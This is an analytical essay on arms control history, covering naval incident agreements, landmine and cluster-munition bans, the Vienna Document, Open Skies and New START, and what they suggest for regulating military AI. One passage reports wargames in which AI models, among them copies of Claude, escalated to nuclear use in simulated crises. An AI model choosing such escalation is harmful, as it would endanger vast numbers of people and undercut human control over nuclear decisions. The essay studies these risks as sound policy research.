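The best real-world evidence comes from the Cold War. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber that had been making close passes over the American aircraft carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) recounts that the Soviet and American navies had bumped each other's ships and staged mock attacks for years. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

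Pedrozo and the Federation of American Scientists set out its terms. Each side must:

- keep its ships well clear of the other's, and not get in the way of its formations or of ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling;
- keep its own formations from manoeuvring in busy shipping lanes;
- watch the other side's ships only from a safe distance;
- use agreed signals when ships are in sight of each other, and warn ships when submarines are exercising nearby;
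- refrain from mock attacks, from launching objects towards the other side's ships, and from shining lights on their bridges;
- fly cautiously near the other side's ships and aircraft, with no aerobatics above ships;
- normally give three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents, and the navies meet every year to review them. In 1973 the two governments also banned mock attacks on civilian ships. The agreement does not limit the size or weapons of either navy.

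Most of these rules restrain conduct and only a few involve sharing information, so the agreement does not isolate the effect of disclosure. The ban on mock attacks is a prohibition, though it forbids a behaviour rather than a weapon. The proposed agreement on autonomous incidents also combines restraints on conduct with information sharing.

The yearly meetings continued when relations were bad, though sometimes with difficulty. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of violating the agreement six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). In July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea,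 the US and Russian navies met in Moscow to discuss Russian interceptions of American aircraft and encounters between ships, the US Navy reported.

### Why dangerous encounters became rarer

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. The figures come from another writer, without a definition of an incident or yearly counts. Definitions clearly vary. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a history by David Winkler that begins in 1945 lists only about 250 hostile encounters. At 100 incidents a year, it would take just two and a half years to reach that total. The decline itself is better established than its size. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

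The agreement may not explain the whole fall in incidents, because relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving in 1972 and the two governments may simply have told their captains to behave. But better relations cannot explain the whole fall either. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. Lehman's remark also dates from a time when relations were much colder. Still, the *Harlan County* episode suggests that politics mattered.

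New international rules on avoiding collisions took effect only in July 1977, too late to explain a drop by 1974. Both navies may already have decided to stop, which is harder to rule out. According to an Air University review of Winkler's book, they cooperated partly because of political tension. Pedrozo adds that both countries wanted free access to the oceans and the agreement gave the Soviet Navy prestige. Numbers also tend to fall after an unusually bad period, whatever governments do. The agreement probably reduced dangerous encounters, but nobody can say by how much.

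American and Chinese experience suggests that talks are not enough. In 1998 the two countries agreed to hold yearly consultations on safety at sea. They borrowed much of the 1972 text but left out its special signalling system, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In 2009 Chinese government vessels and two cargo ships obstructed the USNS *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, and tried to snag its towed equipment.

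Pedrozo doubts that a closer copy of the 1972 agreement would have prevented this. The two governments disagree about whether foreign armed forces may operate in the waters off China's coast, so many of the encounters were deliberate. Much of the harassment also came from fishing boats and civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies does not cover. An agreement on uncrewed boats would have the same gap if it left out drones launched by a coast guard or a fishing fleet.

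Deliberate acts have also strained the original agreement. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea.

### When openness alarms a rival or invites attack

Openness can also make a conflict more likely. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents came to believe its announcements, took advantage and won all four games. A rival could similarly exploit a navy that truthfully promises never to fire first, since it would know how far it could push before anyone fired.

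Predictable behaviour did not always invite aggression. In a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither went beyond nuclear posturing. Two copies of Claude also found each other's threats credible, but they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. Disclosure can calm a state that wrongly fears its rival, but if the rival's intentions are threatening, it will confirm that fear.

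The danger is greatest when a state fears losing its weapons to a surprise attack. In Payne's games, two of the three moves to all-out nuclear war came in a scenario built around fear of a first strike. If a government reveals that its AI can track a rival's mobile missiles, the rival may launch them early in a crisis. If the government reveals that its own command network would break down under attack, it gives the rival a reason to strike first.

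The 1972 agreement largely avoided this problem because the two navies told each other about manoeuvres and accidents, not about how ready they were for war. States could follow the same rule with military AI. Secrecy also has risks, as the Soviet alert during the 1983 NATO exercise showed.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Nuclear command is the hardest test for both regimes because a mistake there would do the most damage and rivals can see the least of what happens. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said so in some form. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

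A government that doesn't want to automate its launch decisions gives up little under the Lima statement, but other governments may see a use for automation. According to Payne's summary, *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) finds that a nuclear threat may be more believable when a machine would carry it out, because no frightened leader could back down. A weak state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has the strongest reason to build such a system and to tell its enemies about it. Disclosure would then serve as a threat, and only a ban would address the danger.

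The statement also covers only the final decision. Suppose a program reports 40 incoming missiles with 97 per cent confidence and ranks three responses, and a president with ten minutes to decide picks the top-ranked one. A human has controlled the decision, as promised, even if the missiles do not exist. CNAS points out that machine learning needs large amounts of data, which do not exist for rare events such as a nuclear attack, so the program's confidence might mean very little.

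A verified ban could go further by keeping AI out of warning systems as well as launch decisions. But inspectors would learn the weak points of the networks that connect sensors, leaders and missiles, so their visits could increase the fear of a first strike that the ban was meant to reduce. Washington and Moscow would also start from a poor position because New START, the treaty that limited their nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

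A more modest step would extend the Lima statement to warnings of attack. Each government could promise never to treat an attack as real based only on an AI system's warning, say in general terms which independent evidence its officers must check, and agree to use the hotline if a system raises a false alarm. It should not name the sensors, because an enemy could then try to blind them or feed them false signals. The promise would be as hard to verify as the Lima statement, but it would cover the stage at which software is most likely to mislead a leader.

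## How long such agreements last when a weapon becomes valuable

A promise about how officers check an attack warning is worth little if a government drops it as soon as relations get worse. Arms agreements come under strain when a member decides that it needs a weapon it gave up, or that letting an enemy know what it is doing has become too dangerous. Russia's war in Ukraine has strained several bans and several disclosure agreements at once, so we can compare them.

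Neither bans nor disclosure agreements have held up well between enemies. Countries that felt threatened by Russia left the landmine ban, and Russia stopped telling its neighbours about its forces. Disclosure broke down sooner and with less notice, but losing it did not leave any country short of weapons.

### Two centuries of agreements

Wan and colleagues analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight:

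- Verified compliance: an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- Consultation: members can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- No oversight.

The last group was the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

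These figures come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and they count agreements without measuring what the agreements achieved. In 1817 Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, without inspectors. That agreement is still in force, mainly because the two countries stopped being enemies. The INF Treaty, which had intrusive inspections, ended in 2019. A fall in new agreements is also weak evidence about how the old ones are doing. Inspectors still work under the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s, so states have had no need to write another treaty on chemical weapons.

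### Five countries leave the landmine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Willing governments negotiated it outside the CCW, as with the later Oslo Process. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites figures from Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' yearly report, that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using the weapon.

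Five members left between December 2025 and February 2026. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025) gives the dates they joined, and MAG, a mine-clearance charity, gives the dates they left.

| State | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

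In a joint statement published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence, the Baltic and Polish defence ministers said Russia had made the region much less safe. They wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. According to South Asia Times' *Poland and Baltic States to Dump Landmines Treaty Citing Russian Threat*, Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, told Reuters that Finland had studied how Russia fights in Ukraine, and that Russia's mass use of infantry was a reason to reconsider mines.

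Häkkänen's remark is unusually good evidence that military value can undo a ban. He gave a battlefield reason for valuing mines more before Finland decided to leave, so there is no need to infer their value from the exit. But Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so a greater threat does not always lead a state to leave.

The Mine Ban Treaty does not let a country withdraw during an armed conflict, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other members rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension. The rejection had little practical effect. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Landmine Monitor found Ukraine had been using mines.

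The treaty still binds 162 countries, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently. Most of the 162 do not expect an invasion, so their membership is weak evidence of what they would do if they needed mines.

The ban's influence on states outside it has also weakened. The Biden administration restricted American use of landmines in 2022, then agreed in late 2024 to give some to Ukraine. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy, including its geographic limits. Any restraint that stigma placed on the United States depended on who was president and how badly an ally needed the weapon.

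### Who still uses cluster munitions

Lithuania's parliament also voted on 18 July 2024 to leave the treaty against cluster munitions. Officials cited Russia's use of the weapons and the need for every available means of defence (Militarnyi, *Lithuania Withdraws from Cluster Munitions Ban, Citing Security Concerns*, 2025). The government notified the UN on 6 September, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 (United Nations, *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2025). Carlos Sorreta, the Philippine ambassador who presided over the treaty's meetings, said no state had previously left a multilateral treaty banning a whole class of weapons (Sorreta, *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania’s effective withdrawal*, 2025).

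The remaining members have complied well. The 2026 Cluster Munition Monitor, as summarised by Mines Action Canada (2026), found no confirmed case of a country using, making or transferring the weapons after joining. Forty-two members have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions.

Five states outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. The Cluster Munition Monitor found new production in nine countries, including China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea. The United States and Turkey have disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026).

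These lists overlap closely with the list of states that have the most at stake in military AI. Of the ten military powers whose positions on autonomous weapons appear in the earlier table, only Britain and France belong to the cluster-munitions treaty. The other eight have all recently used cluster munitions, made them or planned to supply them. A treaty on autonomous weapons that copied the Oslo Process could easily have a similar membership.

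The members' good record may mean that the treaty restrains them, or that it attracted only countries with little use for the weapon. Lithuania's exit fits the second explanation better, but it is only one case, and Britain and France, both serious military powers, gave up a weapon they had.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining, and Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Russia has not fully complied either. Wan and colleagues note that major powers blocked a verification protocol in 2001 and now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons.

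The ban on biological weapons has survived cheating, partly because most armies see little use for a weapon that spreads unpredictably and could infect their own troops. Military AI does not have this drawback, so states would be more tempted to cheat on a ban, and their cheating would be at least as hard to prove.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised since 1987 to exchange yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and related work, but in most years fewer than half have filed one. More than 100 governments a year reported to the UN's register of international arms sales around 2000, but far fewer did by the late 2010s. Most of these lapses happened because reporting takes staff time and nobody punishes a government for missing a year, not because of war. Reporting under a disclosure regime for military AI could decline in the same way, especially if dozens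 of countries with no dispute between them had to fill in long forms.

### How Russia stopped reporting to its neighbours

The Vienna Document, under which the OSCE's members exchange military data and host inspections, failed for political reasons. It broke down in stages:

- In 2021 Ukraine asked Russia to explain its military activity near the border. Russia replied that it was not obliged to answer. Other countries also tried to use the document's procedure for unusual military activity, in April and again in December.
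- In early 2022, shortly before the invasion, Russia said it would accept no more inspections, citing the COVID-19 pandemic.
- On 16 January 2023 the head of its delegation, Konstantin Gavrilov, wrote that Russia would not supply that year's data.

Gavrilov's stated reasons were that the Czech Republic had suspended its obligations towards Russia and Ukraine had refused to take part. According to Mamul.am, Russia also complained that the Netherlands had removed it from the list of countries receiving Dutch data. The information had been due by mid-December 2022, which is why some accounts date Russia's departure to that year.

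By February 2023, 50 of the 57 states had reported, including Ukraine, which reported late. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) confirms that the electronic exchanges continued. The exchange therefore stopped where it mattered most and survived mainly among countries that had no reason to fear one another.

Russia's earlier war on Ukraine had exposed the limits of inspection. In March 2014 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to invite foreign officers to observe military activity on its territory. Armed men turned them back at the entrance to Crimea, which Russian forces had seized. In April separatists captured a German-led inspection team in the eastern city of Sloviansk and held it for more than a week. Inspectors could report on the areas they reached, but not on the forces that worried Ukraine most.

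Blaming the Vienna Document for failing to stop either attack would be unfair. Zagorski (2024), in *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE*, points out that arms control can lower the risk of an unintended war but cannot prevent a deliberate one. It can, however, give more warning. With hindsight, Russia's refusals in 2021 and early 2022 were a warning, but they were harder to interpret at the time because many countries had stopped hosting inspections during the pandemic and Russia gave the same excuse.

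### The end of observation flights

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It limited no weapons, so it was almost purely a disclosure agreement. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, write that information from the flights was critical to the US response to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. The United States could also show the pictures to allies and opponents without revealing what its spy satellites could see.

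The first Trump administration withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, citing Russian violations. Russia left in 2021. Egel and Vaynman think the United States lost by leaving, because even a treaty that Russia sometimes broke provided information that was otherwise hard to get. Countries without good satellites probably lost more.

A disclosure agreement with many members is vulnerable because an enemy can get information through another member. Zagorski describes reports of this problem in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which combined ceilings on weapons with data exchange. Russia completed its withdrawal in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended the treaty the same day. One reported motive for the suspension was to end the American obligation to share information about deployments, which Russia could get through Belarus, an ally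 that was still a member. Russia had a similar worry about Open Skies, since America's allies could still fly over Russian territory and pass the pictures to Washington.

### New START lost its inspections before its limits

New START, signed in 2010, is the best case for comparing the two approaches because it contained both. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and required them to exchange data and accept inspections.

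Disclosure under New START ended before the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons did. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in what Perkovich calls the treaty's "transparency process". It said it would still respect the limits, which stayed in force until the treaty expired in February 2026.

This sequence counts against the view that disclosure is the more durable kind of agreement. The war made secrecy much more valuable to Russia but barely changed its need for long-range warheads, since it already had plenty. When President Vladimir Putin announced the suspension, he complained that Western countries were helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Staying within the limits required little sacrifice from Russia by comparison, and the lack of inspections also made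 its compliance harder to prove.

After New START expired, the United States and Russia reportedly had a handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) saw little agreement on what a new deal might contain. Putin had offered to respect the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that by August a source saw no dialogue under way.

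In July, the Russian diplomat Gennady Gatilov went further, saying the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back into service quickly and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reported the claim for Russian state media, which has an interest in blaming Washington. Even Gatilov said the United States was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads. So the end of the limits had not, by then, led to an open race, although both countries were free to start one.

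In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks (AP, *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026). China and Russia said the three leaders also reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war. Renshaw and Hunnicutt judged that Trump's trip had produced few tangible victories (*China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, 2026).

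Talks about risk are a much smaller step than a new ceiling on warheads, but three rivals were able to agree to them within a year of losing the old ceiling. Disclosure may therefore be quicker to restart than limits, even though it was quicker to stop. The Shenzhen talks have not yet produced any disclosure.

### Agreements that survived cheating

Wan and colleagues believe that states accept verification only when they trust each other and both face great danger. Egel and Vaynman argue instead that arms control has never rested on blind trust and that a rival only has to see some benefit in cooperating. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty in the tense 1980s and SALT I in a calmer period.

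These agreements also survived cheating. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty with its Krasnoyarsk radar, and SALT II by developing a new missile and encrypting test data that it was supposed to share. Many Americans wanted to leave the agreements, but both survived, and the two countries negotiated the INF and START treaties while the disputes continued. More recently, Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention that bans them, and other members did not follow its example.

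Perkovich notes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to leave them. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and later from the nuclear deal with Iran, although the other side was complying in both cases. A state may also cheat because the military balance has shifted against it since it signed. Perkovich therefore suggests that the parties may need to adjust the balance of forces to preserve an agreement. The balance in military AI could shift within months, so an agreement that nobody could amend would probably not last long.

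Egel and Vaynman propose giving members milder ways to respond to a violation than leaving the agreement. The Iran deal, for instance, let other countries restore sanctions without ending it. A disclosure regime could similarly let a navy withhold its next patrol notice from a rival that had failed to send one.

Their case has weakened since they made it in March 2021. They cited the Vienna Document as a framework that had endured after relations with Russia soured, but Russia invaded Ukraine less than a year later. The history they cite supports the narrower claim that agreements can survive tension and some cheating as long as both sides still gain from them.

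### Whether either regime outlasts a rise in military value

When a weapon becomes more valuable, a threatened state under a ban has to choose between the treaty and the weapon, and the five countries on NATO's eastern side chose the weapon. A threatened state can keep both under a disclosure agreement, but it may no longer be willing to let an enemy see how many weapons it has, where they are or how they work.

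As military AI becomes more valuable, states would likely face pressure to abandon a disclosure agreement almost as soon as they would a ban. The more an army depends on drones that resist jamming, the more it needs to hide how an enemy could fool them.

The disclosures that have lasted tend to reveal little that an enemy could use. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's civilian nuclear facilities and to exchange lists of them. Perkovich reports that they have implemented the agreement despite fighting each other since. A nuclear power station is hard to hide, so listing one gives little away. The yearly naval meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which dealt with past encounters instead of future plans, also survived serious crises. By contrast, inspections of Russia's missile bases and reports on the structure of its army stopped during the war.

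A government may also stop disclosing information to demonstrate resolve. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that a state that seems too eager for an agreement invites its rival to demand more concessions. The more often American officials say that a hotline matters, the more China can show resolve by not answering it. Leaving a ban is less useful as a gesture because it is slower and more public.

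Some bans have lasted a long time before coming under strain. The five states that left the landmine treaty had kept to it for 13 to 22 years and destroyed their stocks in that time. They joined when an invasion seemed unlikely. A ban on autonomous weapons would not begin in such calm conditions, because armies already use them.

### Which lapse leaves a state more exposed

When a ban collapses, a state that complied with it is left without the weapon. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making landmines again now that they have left the landmine treaty, but their armies must rely on the weapons they already have until the factories deliver. A rival has time to prepare when a state gives six months' notice of withdrawal, but gets no warning if the state cheats.

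With software, the gap could be shorter but more dangerous. Suppose two countries ban drones that attack without human approval, and each keeps 5,000 drones that people fly by radio. One secretly develops the forbidden software and installs it in a week. The other has suitable aircraft but needs perhaps six months to write the software, test it and train its crews. During those months, an enemy can ground much of its fleet by jamming the radio links. If the other country skips the testing to catch up sooner, its drones might cause the accident that both countries feared.

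If the same two countries had agreed only to notify each other of exercises and explain accidents, both would still have the same drones and software after the agreement ended. They would lose the notices and perhaps the hotline, which would matter in a crisis but would not change which side was stronger.

A disclosure regime can still do harm after it lapses. A government cannot take back what it has revealed, and a base or a tactical doctrine is much harder to change than a radio frequency. The side that stops sharing last also gives away more than it receives, which may be why the Netherlands reportedly stopped sending its data to Russia. An end to disclosure can also frighten a rival, particularly one that had come to expect a notice before every exercise.

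How much a state loses when a transparency agreement ends depends on what it can learn by other means. The United States could replace some of what it learned from Open Skies flights with its own satellites. A smaller country that had spent less on intelligence because it relied on its neighbour's declarations might not find out about a build-up until troops crossed the border.
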